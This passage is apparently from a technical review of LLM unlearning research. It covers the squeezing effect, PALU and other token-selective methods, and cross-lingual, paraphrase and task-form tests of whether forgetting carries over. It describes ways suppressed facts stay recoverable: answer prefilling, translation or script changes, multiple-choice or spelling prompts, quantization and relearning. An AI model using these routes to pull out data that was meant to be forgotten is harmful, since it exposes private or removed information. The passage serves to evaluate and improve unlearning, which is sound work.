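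NPO follows roughly the same path as gradient ascent. For a single training answer, its gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by the strength in the first table, so it changes the speed but not the direction. With β = 1, that strength has fallen to about 0.02 by the time the probability of "Portuguese" reaches 0.005. An NPO run would therefore stay near a fact probability of 0.70 for a long time, with "She writes in Portuguese" as the most likely answer.

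Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland named this the squeezing effect in their work on fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues adopted the term for unlearning. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, attributes the effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already disfavours but that still produce an oversized gradient, rather than to preference training as such. The Velt calculation shows the same pattern. Between the fifth and tenth steps, "Portuguese" has almost no probability left for gradient ascent to remove, but the term 1 − p_t is close to its maximum, and the probability of "She writes in Portuguese" more than doubles.

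### What shared weights change

A real language model has no separate logit for each answer. It computes all its logits from the same weights, so a step that changes "Portuguese" in one place also changes other tokens in other places. Ren and Sutherland describe this by splitting the effect of a training step into three factors. For any answer to any prompt, the change in its log-probability is approximately

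Δ log P ≈ −η × A × K × G

G, the residual, is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits of the training example. For gradient ascent, it is 1 − p_t for the target and −p_j for everything else, as derived above. Li and colleagues print it with the opposite sign, which is the residual of ordinary training. K, the kernel, measures how strongly a change in the logits of the training example carries over to the logits of the answer in question. A, the softmax term, turns changes in logits into changes in log-probability by subtracting the probability-weighted average change from each.

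Free logits are the special case in which K applies each change only to the same logit. For a small step in the Velt example, the log-probability of "Portuguese" then falls by 0.41η. The log-probability of "She writes in Portuguese" rises by 0.34η and that of a very rare answer by 0.19η, only because the softmax keeps the probabilities summing to one.

In a real model, K can also make rewordings less likely. The probability of "She writes in Portuguese" is the product of its token probabilities. Gradient ascent on the one-word answer raises the probability of "She" as an alternative first word. But it also makes "Portuguese" less likely in a context about Mara Velt, and some of that effect may carry over to the position after "She writes in". Suppose "She" becomes 1.33 times as likely, while the probability of "Portuguese" after "She writes in" drops from 0.95 to 0.50. The probability of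 the whole sentence then falls from 0.15 to about 0.105, and the difference goes to sentences such as "She writes in Spanish". If the carry-over is weak, the rewording gains probability, as it does with free logits. The algebra alone therefore doesn't determine whether suppressing one answer raises or lowers the fact probability.

The decomposition is also an approximation. It describes one small step, leaves out terms that grow with the square of the step size, and, as Li and colleagues use it, assumes that the kernel stays fairly stable during training. Extending the formula from single labels to sentences requires a further argument, because each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) relies on teacher forcing, the usual practice of training the model to predict each token from the written answer so far instead of from its own output.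 This fixes the earlier tokens, so the same formula applies to the whole answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) avoids the complication by analysing only the first token.

### Evidence from TOFU

Li and colleagues tested whether probability moves to rewordings. They used TOFU with 20 authors to forget. They collected a range of answers from the original model with beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial answers at once, and sorted these answers by probability into a high band (top 20%), a middle band (next 40%) and a low band (bottom 40%). A judge then rated how close each answer was in meaning to the reference answer.

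The high band was closest to the reference answers. The researchers rated a model's answers after NPO between the middle and high bands, only slightly below the high one. The retrained model's answers were considerably less similar to the reference answers. The gap between the NPO model and the retrained model is better evidence of surviving knowledge than the NPO score alone, because the comparison accounts for lucky guesses.

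The researchers also tracked the log-probabilities of the bands during unlearning. As the reference answers became less likely, both gradient ascent and NPO at first made the high band more likely. The gain persisted under NPO, which fits the calculation with free logits, where NPO slows down once it has suppressed the reference answer and leaves the strongest alternatives in place. Under gradient ascent, continued training wrecked the model and the probability of the high band collapsed as well. With free logits the strongest alternative would keep gaining, so this collapse probably comes from damage to the shared weights.

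One of their examples closely resembles the Velt question. When asked which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes in, the original model answered that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After NPO it answered "She mainly writes in English", which counts as mostly forgotten under word-overlap scores. Gradient difference and SimNPO did no better. After gradient difference, the model repeated the answer it had been trained to suppress but ended it after "English", which still states the fact.

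Beam search returns probable answers, so even the low band probably contains few of the rare wordings that make up the tail in the Velt example. A rise in the high band's probability also does not show how often the model states the fact, because an answer can closely resemble the reference answer and still name the wrong language.

The judge's instructions are another weakness. They describe a rating of 5 as both "success" and identical meaning, but identical meaning is a failure when the goal is to forget.

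Li and colleagues give seven further NPO answers as cases of surviving knowledge, but three of them are weak evidence because the question already contains the main detail. For instance, one question asks how being born in Baghdad influenced an author's work, and the answer mentions Baghdad. A retrained model could have written much the same. Another example is stronger. When asked which book by Xin Lee Williams follows the theme of "The Town That Drowned", the model still gave the right title, "The Village That Vanished", which it could hardly have guessed.

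Zhang and colleagues describe a different outcome for NPO with a retain term. In the TOFU answers they print, the model keeps the sentence pattern but fills in wrong details. They suggest that the retain term preserves the patterns of normal answers while NPO removes the specific facts. Raising the retain term's weight from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and general ability, but forget quality had fallen again at a weight of 5. The squeezing effect allows both outcomes, since a wrong answer in a familiar pattern can also be a likely alternative.

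### When the probability goes to random tokens

In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the five most probable next tokens before and after unlearning on KnowUnDo, a dataset of private details that GPT-4 made up. They call the pattern they found a probability seesaw, because lowering one token's probability raises that of others.

They describe the seesaw as having two stages in Llama 2, which had several likely candidates for the next token. First, suppressing the top token makes another likely token the most probable one. Their NPO model was at this stage. The original model's second choice had become the first, and such a token can still lead to a private detail. If training continues, it also suppresses the new top tokens, and the probability scatters over random tokens, as it had in the gradient-ascent model.

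Gemma 2, a smaller model, had a single sharp peak. Suppression spread the peak's probability fairly evenly over random tokens, and no other sensible token took the lead along the way. The proportional rule gives the same result. Suppose the target token has a probability of 0.98 and 200 other tokens share the remaining 0.02 equally. Removing the target raises each of the others from 0.0001 to 0.005, so none stands out. The model no longer gives the answer at this point in the text, and it has no sensible replacement.

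Zhai and colleagues see a similar danger in suppressing only the most likely token. When they limited their method to that token, the model's general-ability score fell to about 0.0001, which they attribute to probability moving easily to synonyms. However, that score comes from questions outside the forget set, so it shows that the model was damaged but doesn't show where the probability went.

The strength of the unlearning seems to determine which stage a model ends up in. With NPO and a retain term that kept the model close to its original predictions, Xu and colleagues counted 82% of the KnowUnDo facts as forgotten, and GPT-4o rated the fluency of the answers at 4.65 out of 5. When they added SURE, which applies a large learning rate to the most relevant weights, the share rose to 100% but fluency fell to 1.01. The 100% is weaker evidence of forgetting than it seems, because their measure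 counts a fact as forgotten when the answer lacks most of the key names, so unreadable answers always count. They used the SURE versions of both gradient ascent and NPO for the token comparison, which helps explain why their NPO model mostly produced unreadable text while Li and colleagues' NPO models gave fluent rewordings.

Even the models with unreadable output retained some of the facts they were meant to forget. When Xu and colleagues converted the weights to a less precise number format, the share of forgotten facts dropped by 9.7% for gradient ascent and 18.2% for NPO, and some of the private details reappeared.

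## Is it enough to block the first telling token?

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so an unlearning method need not suppress every token in it. In the earlier "In Lisbon" example, "In" has probability 0.8, "Lis" 0.5 and "bon" 0.9. "Lis" is the telling token, the first one that reveals the fact. If training cuts its probability to 0.001, the answer's probability falls from 0.36 to about 0.0007. The same change suppresses the enormous number of longer answers that begin with "In Lis", because their combined probability cannot exceed 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008. It doesn't suppress "In", which the model needs for other answers.

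The argument covers only answers that begin with "In Lis". In "She was born in Lisbon", "Lis" follows different words and has a separate probability.

### A tree of answers

The possible answers to a prompt form a tree. The root is the end of the prompt, each step adds one token, and the text between the root and any point is a prefix. The same token after two different prefixes counts as two steps. A meaning class is a set of complete paths through the tree, and suppressing it requires blocking at least one step on every path in the set.

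The table shows part of the tree for the question about Mara Velt's language, assuming that "Portuguese" and "Camões" are single tokens and that the answer ends right after either one.

| Prefix | Probability of reaching the prefix | Telling token | Probability of the token there | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 1 | "Portuguese" | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "She writes in" | 0.158 | "Portuguese" | 0.95 | 0.15 |
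| "Mara Velt writes in" | 0.105 | "Portuguese" | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| "Her novels are in" | 0.063 | "Portuguese" | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| "The language of" | 0.025 | "Camões" | 0.80 | 0.02 |

With rarer wordings included, the fact probability is 0.80. Suppose an engineer cuts "Portuguese" to 1% of its earlier probability, but only as the opening word. If the other openings grow in proportion, the fact probability falls only to 0.67. Cutting "Portuguese" to 1% after the next three prefixes as well lowers it to about 0.175. Nearly all of the remaining probability comes from the rarer wordings (0.13) and "The language of Camões" (0.03).

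This is lower than the 0.29 that remained after removing all five complete answers and rescaling the rest. Blocking a token mid-sentence shifts its probability to other endings of the same sentence. A model that has already written "She writes in" can continue with "Spanish", but it can no longer open with "The language of Camões".

Some of those other endings may state the fact. Suppose "her native Portuguese" originally had a probability of 0.02 after "She writes in". Blocking "Portuguese" there raises this ending's probability to about 0.40, which brings the fact probability back up to about 0.27.

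If an engineer did manage to block a step on every path, the tree would give a guarantee. Let ε be the highest total probability that the blocked tokens have after any one prefix. Then

P(fact) ≤ ε × (average number of prefixes with a blocked step that an answer passes through)

With ε = 0.001 and three such prefixes per answer, the model would state the fact at most three times in a thousand runs.

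Blocking steps takes less work than listing answers. In the earlier recipe for 1,800 answers about Velt, the closing remarks no longer matter because they come after the telling token. That leaves 120 prefixes, each with three names for the language, or 360 steps to block. But every new wording before the telling token adds more steps. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) concede in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* that a small change to an early token can alter everything the model writes afterwards, and that analysing all possible paths is infeasible.

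### PALU

Zhai and colleagues built their method, PALU (Prefix-Aware Localized Unlearning), on the idea that disrupting the start of a sensitive phrase is enough. Zhai and colleagues train on each forget-set answer in four steps:

1. A language model marks the sensitive phrases. In TOFU these make up a little over a quarter of the tokens. The researchers checked the labels by hand, found them more than 98% accurate and corrected the errors.
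2. PALU selects the first N tokens of each phrase, normally three.
3. At each selected position, training pushes the K highest logits towards a common value c. The original model determines which K tokens these are, normally 5,000 of them, and c is the average of all the current model's logits.
4. At ordinary tokens, training penalises any departure from the original model's probabilities. The remaining tokens of the sensitive phrase have no loss at all.

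The loss at a selected position is

L = (1/K) × Σ (zᵢ − c)², over the K tokens

PALU addresses the squeezing effect by flattening the target token's strongest competitors too. If the K logits became exactly equal, none of those tokens could have a probability above 1/K, which is 0.0002 for K = 5,000. But plausible wrong answers such as "Spanish" also lose their advantage. One of PALU's printed answers describes an author's father as "a everybody's friend".

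The main test used TOFU with 10 authors to forget:

| Model | Version | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Retrained | 1.00 | 0.627 |
| Llama 2 7B | NPO | 0.63 | 0.592 |
| Llama 2 7B | PALU | 0.71 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Retrained | 1.00 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NPO | 0.63 | 0.601 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PALU | 0.92 | 0.616 |

Model utility measures performance on everything the model should keep. PALU nearly closes the utility gap between NPO and the retrained model on Llama 2, and closes about half of it on Llama 3.1.

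It is harder to judge whether PALU forgets more than NPO. Forget quality is the p-value of a test for a difference from the retrained model, and a value above 0.05 means the test found no difference. PALU (0.71) and NPO (0.63) both pass, so the gap between them is weak evidence that PALU forgets more. The difference is clearer on MUSE's news articles, where PALU scored 0.44 on questions about the forgotten articles and NPO scored 0.60, compared with 0.33 for the retrained model.

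PALU also suppressed the forget-set text more than retraining would. Zhai and colleagues scored how familiar this text was to the model compared with unseen text, from 0 (always less familiar) to 1 (always more). On Llama 3.1, PALU scored 0.14 and the retrained model 0.36. An outsider with access to the model's probabilities might therefore notice the tampering.

The position of the suppressed tokens mattered. On Llama 2 7B, suppressing the first three tokens of each phrase gave a forget quality of 0.71, compared with 0.11 for three random tokens and 0.63 for the whole phrase. On the 13B version, the score was 0.25 with one token, 0.50 with three, and 0.58 with either five or the whole phrase. All these scores pass the 0.05 threshold, so the ranking is only suggestive, but it doesn't support blocking only the first token. Most sensitive phrases in TOFU are two to six tokens long, so three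 tokens often cover at least half the phrase, and the experiment provides little evidence about long passages.

On the 13B model, flattening more logits raised forget quality from 0.25 at K = 1,000 to 0.50 at K = 5,000. Forget quality stayed at 0.50 at K = 10,000 and fell to 0.39 with the full vocabulary.

PALU trains only on the prefixes that occur in the reference answers. If the reference answer is "Mara Velt writes in Portuguese", PALU flattens the logits after "Mara Velt writes in". The probabilities after "She writes in" change only if the effect carries over through the shared weights.

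In one of the printed answers, a telling token comes back after a different prefix. The question asks which writers influenced an invented romance author, and the reference answer lists them as "including Nicholas Sparks and Nora Roberts". PALU's model wrote "including Barbara Cartland and Nicholas", so "Nicholas" did not appear directly after "including" but did appear after "Barbara Cartland and". This may be chance, since Sparks is a well-known romance novelist, but the retrained model named two other writers.

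### What remains behind a blocked step

Blocking "Lis" leaves the probability of "bon" after "In Lis" at 0.9. *Leak@k* tested models unlearned with other methods by sampling 500 answers to each question about MUSE's news articles. For the answers that revealed the forgotten fact, it recorded the probability of each sensitive token given the text before it. Once the first sensitive token had appeared, the model gave the rest much higher probabilities.

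In one example, the question is how much a practical driving test costs in Northern Ireland, and the answer is £45.50. The model gave "4" an average probability of 0.18 after "£". It gave "5" 0.64 after "£4", and a later digit 0.86. These averages come from only two leaking answers.

High confidence in the later tokens doesn't prove that the model remembers them. Many prices end in 50 pence, and few words other than "Lisbon" start with "Lis". In Koh and colleagues' measurements on TOFU, a retrained model that had never seen the forgotten authors still gave the key tokens of the reference answers an average probability of 0.415, presumably because many of them are easy to guess from the preceding text. A fair test would compare the unlearned model's confidence after the first sensitive token with the retrained model's, and the driving-test example has no such comparison.

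Still, blocking the first telling token is output suppression even when it works, because nothing in PALU's loss removes the stored continuation. The protection depends on the blocked step. At a probability of 0.0007, "In Lisbon" has about an even chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples. If training had cut "bon" to 0.001 as well, the chance would be less than one in a thousand. Users who can write the beginning of the model's answer, such as people running an open model, can just type "In Lis" and let the model finish.

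### Choosing which tokens to suppress

The strongest case for suppressing only some tokens is that the model keeps more of its other abilities. *Selective Forgetting* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt at this. Wang and colleagues worried that an attacker could add general knowledge to a personal record and then ask for the record's deletion, which would damage the model if every token were suppressed. Their method, SEUL, applies gradient ascent only to sensitive phrases. On four sets of dialogues, Llama 2's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 9.0 to 16.3 with SEUL and to 21.0 with gradient ascent on whole passages.

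SEUL finds sensitive phrases either by prompting ChatGPT or by picking tokens to which the model gives a relatively low probability. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) instead compares two assistant models, for example one trained on all the data and one trained only on the retain set. If their probabilities for a token differ by more than a threshold, the token probably carries information from the forget set. This method, selective unlearning, then suppresses that token and the two on either side. On MUSE's news articles, selective unlearning left a retained-knowledge score of 0.20, compared with 0.17 when every token was suppressed, and forgetting was almost as complete. The original model scored 0.55, so most of the damage remained.

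Applying the loss only to the right tokens still affects other tokens. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues had ChatGPT divide TOFU's answers into unwanted and general words, then applied NPO only to the unwanted ones. The general words also became less likely, and model utility still fell by 74%. With NPO on whole answers, utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11. Their method, targeted preference optimization (TPO), adds ordinary training on the general words. It also lowers the logits of the unwanted words directly, because training can otherwise reduce a word's probability by raising the logits of other words. When the model had to forget 20 authors, TPO preserved about 70% utility.

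TPO's gains on MUSE were uneven. With ordinary training on the retain set added to both methods, TPO scored 42.1 on retained knowledge of the Harry Potter collection, and NPO scored 10.6. On the news articles, their retained-knowledge scores were almost the same, at 43.7 for TPO and 42.4 for NPO. TPO also forgot less of the news material it was meant to forget. It scored 54.7 on questions it should no longer have been able to answer, compared with 45.0 for NPO.

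Other methods use the model's own predictions to look for telling tokens. *Unlearning What Matters* (Wu and Zhou, 2026) masks the nouns in the question and selects the answer tokens whose probability changes most, along with tokens about which the model is uncertain. ETW, a method from Koh and colleagues, uses uncertainty alone, weighting each token by the entropy of the model's predictions at that position. For an answer about two parents' jobs, it gave high weights to "Wait" in "Waiter/Waitress" and "Opt" in "Optometrist", the tokens where the answer first becomes clear.

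*Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) introduces ATWU, a method that learns during training which tokens are specific to the forget set. A token counts as specific if the model can suppress it and still do well on the retain set. An invented author's birthplace would meet this test, but "the" would not, because suppressing it would hurt many retained texts. ATWU computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each token from the model's internal activity, and alternates between adjusting these weights and updating the model. It needs no labels, but when its weights were compared with existing ones, a telling token ranked above an ordinary one about 75% of the time, compared with 67–68% for the best alternatives.

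Yüce and colleagues tested forgetting with paraphrased questions, had a judge score the answers, and kept the worst result for each fact. When a model had to forget 20 TOFU authors, ATWU lowered the judge's score by 95% on the forget set and 3.5% on the retain set, while NPO lowered it by 48% and 5%. For ten real people from RWKU, ATWU lowered the scores by 81% and 23%, so the model lost much more of the knowledge it was supposed to keep when the facts to forget came from its main training.

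They also ran an experiment that separates the choice of tokens from the way training suppresses them. They gave a smaller model existing labels for every telling token in TOFU. With plain gradient ascent on those tokens, the judge's score on the forget set fell by only 47%. With a different loss on the same tokens, it fell by 90%. For a token with probability p, that loss is

L = p^β × log p

The loss reaches its minimum at p = e^(−1/β), about 0.007 for β = 0.2, so lowering the token's probability further would not reduce it. The 90% figure is also the best evidence that blocking tokens in one wording can affect other wordings, since the labels covered only the reference answers and the test used paraphrased questions.

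Other ways of choosing tokens did much worse on paraphrases. The table gives results for the same smaller model. The surface score reflects how well the model still reproduces stored answers from the retain set compared with the forget set. The judge-based score is the percentage drop on the forget set minus the percentage drop on the retain set.

| Method | Tokens it suppresses most | Surface score | Judge-based score |
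|---|---|---|---|
| SEUL | Tokens the model finds unlikely | 0.574 | 35.6 |
| Selective unlearning | Tokens on which two simple assistant models differ | 0.559 | 39.7 |
| FUNDIAL | Nouns | 0.712 | 35.4 |
| ETW | Tokens with high entropy | 0.572 | 39.4 |
| ATWU | Tokens with high learned weights | 0.717 | 78.1 |

FUNDIAL almost matches ATWU on the surface score, but its judge-based score is less than half of ATWU's. An engineer who checked only the stored wordings would have rated the two methods nearly equal.

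## Does forgetting carry over to other wordings and languages?

Unlearning trains a model on particular questions and answers, but users can phrase their questions differently. To find out which language Mara Velt writes in, someone can ask a plain question, leave a blank for the model to fill in, or give a list of options. They can do any of these in Turkish, and they can ask for the answer in another language. Each combination of question form and answer form, including their languages, is a way to get the fact from the model.

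After a given question, "Portuguese" and its German equivalent, "Portugiesisch", are two paths through the same tree of possible answers. Asking the question in German changes every probability in that tree. Training that cuts the probability of "Portuguese" to almost zero after the English question might leave "Portuguese", "Portugiesisch", both or neither likely after the German one, so a tester has to measure each case separately.

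Nobody can test every route. With 174 languages on each side there are 30,276 pairs, before any rewording.

### A test in 174 languages

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) ran the widest test so far in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*. They used a language model to translate TOFU's questions and answers, covering 174 combinations of language and writing system. They also reworded the English questions using 25 types of paraphrase, including a control that leaves the wording unchanged.

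The researchers trained separate copies of each of three small models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B) on the TOFU authors, one for each of 27 languages, giving 81 models. They then made each model unlearn 20 of the authors in the language it had learned them in, once with SimNPO, once with gradient difference and once with RMU, which disturbs the model's internal activity. For each of the 81 models, they also retrained a version without those 20 authors in its training data.

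A method that trains for longer usually forgets more, so Skow and colleagues stopped all the runs at a matched point. They took the first saved version of each model that had closed 95% of the gap between the original model and the retrained model in the training language. They then measured residual access on the other routes:

R = (P_unlearned − P_retrained) / (P_original − P_retrained)

P is the probability of the reference answer, adjusted for the answer's length. If P is 0.90 for the original model, 0.10 for the retrained model and 0.30 for the unlearned model, then R is 0.25, and unlearning has removed 75% of the access. Removal above 100% means the answer has become less likely than in a model that never learned the fact.

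| Method | Removal in the training language | Removal with only the question translated | Removal with question and answer translated | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| Gradient difference | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |

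Forgetting carried over well when only the question changed language, with all three methods removing over 90% of the access. It carried over less well when the answer changed language too. Forgetting with RMU looked complete in the training language, but on average RMU left more than a third of the access in the other languages.

Gradient difference has the best averages, but its 110.5% doesn't indicate clean forgetting, because the method pushed many answers below the level of the retrained model. This probably reflects general damage in those languages. Averaging can also let excess suppression in one language cancel out incomplete removal in another. Almost three in ten of the other languages fell short of 90% removal, and in the worst, about a quarter of the access remained.

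Most of the languages in which models kept the most access have little training text, but Russian and Chinese also appear often. After RMU, forgetting worked least well in Russian for 27 of the 70 models in this comparison. After SimNPO, no language stood out; Kannada was the most frequent, with only five models.

There was also less to forget when both the question and the answer were translated. Teaching the facts in one language raised the probability of the reference answer by 0.82 in that language, by 0.47 when only the question was translated, and by 0.09 when both were. Languages with the largest gains during learning also tended to have the largest losses during unlearning. Skow and colleagues warn that this is partly because the gain and the loss are both calculated from the original model's score.

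These figures come from models that learned each fact in a single language. The same researchers also taught models the facts in six languages and then unlearned them in one with SimNPO. Averaged over the choice of unlearning language, the models kept between 72% and 88% of their access to the facts in the other five. When the unlearning used only English, a judge found that 55% of the models' answers across the six languages fully revealed the facts. This experiment is the better guide to deployed models, which have probably been trained on text about a famous person in many languages. Unlearning in all six languages blocks more ways of retrieving the facts but does more damage to the rest of the model.

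Each route's probability is measured for only one reference answer, so the model may still be likely to write "Sie schreibt auf Portugiesisch" even when P is low for "Portugiesisch".

### Paraphrases and scripts

Within English, the wording of the question still affected how accessible the fact remained after unlearning. One model assigned the right name a probability of 0.827 when the prompt began "Tell me the full name of the author", and 0.621 when it began "What is the full name of the author". Both prompts then gave the same birthplace and date, but in a different order.

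To rank the paraphrase types, Skow and colleagues compared them in pairs on the same questions and counted how often each type gave the reference answer the higher probability. Three types came out on top after SimNPO in all three model families:

| Paraphrase type | Comparisons won before unlearning | Comparisons won after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Different modal construction (such as "can" or "might") | 77.7% | 67.6% |
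| Rearranged main and subordinate clauses | 54.5% | 58.8% |
| Different sentence type (such as a command for a question) | 53.7% | 58.1% |

The ranking is weaker evidence about unlearning than it seems, because modal paraphrases already had the highest win rate before unlearning. Their lead shrank afterward, while the other two types gained about four points each. The modal type also covers only 28 questions.

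Changing the script had a much larger effect. Hindi is normally written in the Devanagari script, but many people type it in Latin letters. Skow and colleagues had a model unlearn facts using questions in Latin letters, with the answers always in Devanagari. For a question about which genre an invented author writes in, the probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 in Latin letters. For the same question in Devanagari, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

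Over 16 training runs, the log-probability of the answer fell further when unlearning and testing used the same script than when they used different scripts. The difference was 6.05 with SimNPO and 8.26 with RMU, or factors of about 420 and 3,900 in probability. The runs all stopped after 100 updates instead of at a matched level of forgetting, so they don't show what longer training would have done. But the two questions have the same words in the same order and differ only in spelling, so a method that had removed the fact would have lowered the answer's probability in both scripts.

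Liao and colleagues' NPO model produced only line breaks in English but fluent text in Spanish. This is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because the Spanish text did not answer the question.

### Questions, gaps, options and letters

A change of task can also get around unlearning. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested facts about 200 famous people in four forms:

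- a plain question;
- a sentence with a gap to fill;
- a multiple-choice question, to which the model replies with a label such as "A";
- a question that the model has to answer one letter at a time.

The last two forms require the model to output tokens that unlearning never suppressed. A model trained not to produce "1947" in text about Stephen King can still pick option A when option A is 1947. When asked to spell out an answer, the model produces single letters instead of the answer's usual tokens.

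The table gives the percentage by which each method lowered the probability of the right answer in Llama 3 8B. Refusal training teaches the model to reply "I don't know". DPO here trains it to prefer such a reply to the true answer. Both train on questions and answers, while gradient ascent and NPO train on ordinary text about the person.

| Method | Plain question | Gap to fill | Multiple choice | Letter by letter |
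|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |
| Refusal training | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| DPO | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% |

Forgetting carried over well from training on ordinary text to plain questions and fill-in-the-blank prompts. It carried over less well from training on questions to fill-in-the-blank prompts, and hardly at all to multiple choice. The 58% for refusal training on plain questions overstates how much the model forgot, because the probability of right answers also fell by 48% on questions about facts it should have kept. The model had mostly learned to refuse questions of that kind.

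Multiple-choice tests exaggerate the failure somewhat, because even complete forgetting would leave the right label some probability by chance. Ye and colleagues also had no retrained model to compare with, since retraining Llama 3 without the data on one celebrity is difficult. Still, refusal training only lowered the average probability of the right label from 71.5% to 67.4%, far higher than guessing among several options would give.

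Forgetting can also appear to carry over more than it does. In a second model, Mistral 7B, NPO cut the probability of letter-by-letter answers by 80% for facts in the forget set, but also by 72% for facts outside it, so the model had largely lost the ability to spell out answers.

### Why some languages transfer better than others

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, varied the language of learning and the language of unlearning separately. They taught Qwen2.5-7B about all the TOFU authors in one of five languages, then used DPO to make it forget two of those authors, using each of the five languages in turn. A smaller model scored its answers by checking whether each answer entailed the reference answer and vice versa. The table shows how many points the score fell on questions about the forgotten authors, asked in the language of learning.

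| Learned in | Score before unlearning | Unlearned in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 90 | 7 | 17 | 13 | 16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | 77 | gained 2 | gained 2 | gained 6 |
| German | 90 | 41 | 3 | 86 | 10 | 8 |
| Russian | 95 | 10 | 6 | 11 | 90 | 3 |
| Turkish | 99 | 55 | 17 | 29 | 16 | 95 |

When a model had learned facts in one language, unlearning them in another usually left most of its score intact. The main exception was unlearning in English, which lowered the score by 55 of 99 points for facts learned in Turkish and by 41 of 90 for facts learned in German. Unlearning in other languages had no effect on facts learned in Chinese.

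Xiang and colleagues conclude that transfer is strongest between languages that share both a script and a family, as English and German do. In these figures, script seems to matter more than family, since unlearning in English affected Turkish, which shares only its script, at least as much as it affected German. Each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, however. They also suggest that unlearning transfers most from languages that make up a large share of a model's original training text. This fits the results for English but not for Chinese, where unlearning lowered scores in other languages by at most 17 points.

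The Turkish result seems odd because the model that had learned the authors in Turkish scored only 11 on the same questions in English, which left almost nothing in English to suppress. The researchers' explanation is that the model could retrieve the fact from an English question but could not express the answer in English. They tested this by telling models which language to answer in. A model that had learned the authors in English scored 11 on German questions when it replied in German, and 61 points more when told to reply in English. Language pairs with larger gains from switching the reply language also tended to have stronger unlearning transfer (correlation of 0.50). The same explanation would also account for the high removal figures in the 174-language test when only the question was translated.

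*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) suggests that forgetting may spread between two languages when the model stores a fact for both in overlapping weights, but that traces of the fact may remain where the overlap is incomplete. In *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026), however, unlearning mostly affected the language it was performed in, with partial transfer between similar languages such as English and French.

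### How the model learned the fact

The wording of the original training text also affects how far forgetting spreads. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) taught models the same invented facts in different ways, then made the models unlearn some of them. One version of the training data had a single description of each fact, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father", and another had three paraphrases of that description.

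Researchers tracked how fast the models lost the target facts and other facts during unlearning, testing both with new wordings. A score of 0.5 means the models lost both at the same rate, and a higher score means unlearning was more selective. Models that had learned from paraphrases scored as high or higher in 44 of 48 comparisons. The gains were modest; one of the larger ones raised Gemma 2's score from 0.60 to 0.70.

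Half of those comparisons use a second score that doesn't adjust for how well the model initially knew the facts. The models taught with paraphrases knew them better, so part of their advantage comes from having learned the facts better. The exceptions all occur in the adjusted score. Plausibly, paraphrases lead a model to store a fact in a way that many wordings share, so unlearning one wording also affects the others.

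Wu and colleagues also taught models whole passages, each with many facts about one person. When they tried to remove some of a person's facts and keep the rest, most scores were close to 0.5, so the models lost the facts they were meant to keep along with the others. Scores rose by 0.02 to 0.13 when the researchers removed every fact about a person, so that no passage mixed facts to remove with facts to keep. They rose by 0.09 to 0.14 when the passages were written as separate sentences, one per fact. An engineer can rarely use either change on a finished model, because the training text is already fixed.

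Paraphrases in the training data can also make forgetting harder if some of them stay outside the forget set. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions and answers, each with 50 reworded versions, and then made them unlearn only the originals. In Llama 3.2 1B, seven of eight methods left the model's answers to the reworded questions closer to the stored answers than before it learned the material. The eighth damaged the model's ability to answer at all. With almost every method, a larger model also answered the unlearned question better if its training data had included the rewordings.

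This is not a failure by the usual standard, because a model retrained without the original would still learn the content from the 50 rewordings. Xu and colleagues object to that standard and argue that unlearning should remove a sample's whole influence. Their result illustrates the difference between removing a document and removing a fact. Some of their methods also kept training the model on the remaining data, which by their definition includes the rewordings, so those methods may have been teaching the model the content they were meant to remove.

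Xu and colleagues then used the rewordings only as test questions, not in training. After unlearning, the models' scores on them were between their scores before learning and their scores before unlearning. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that unlearning barely affected the rewordings, but scores in that range could also reflect partial forgetting.

### Sentence structure and relearning

Further training can bring a forgotten fact back even if the new training data doesn't contain it. The paper introducing the BLUR benchmark attributed this to shared topics, because text about Harry Potter revived forgotten Harry Potter passages better than unrelated text did. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noted that BLUR's training sets differed in size, so some models had received more training than others. When they gave each model the same number of training steps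 and took its best result, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, placeholder Latin worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

They then compared topic with sentence structure in TOFU. The models first unlearned ten authors, then trained further on one of two datasets, and were tested on whether they could again give those authors' full names. One dataset contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about different authors' full names, in nearly the same words as the test questions.

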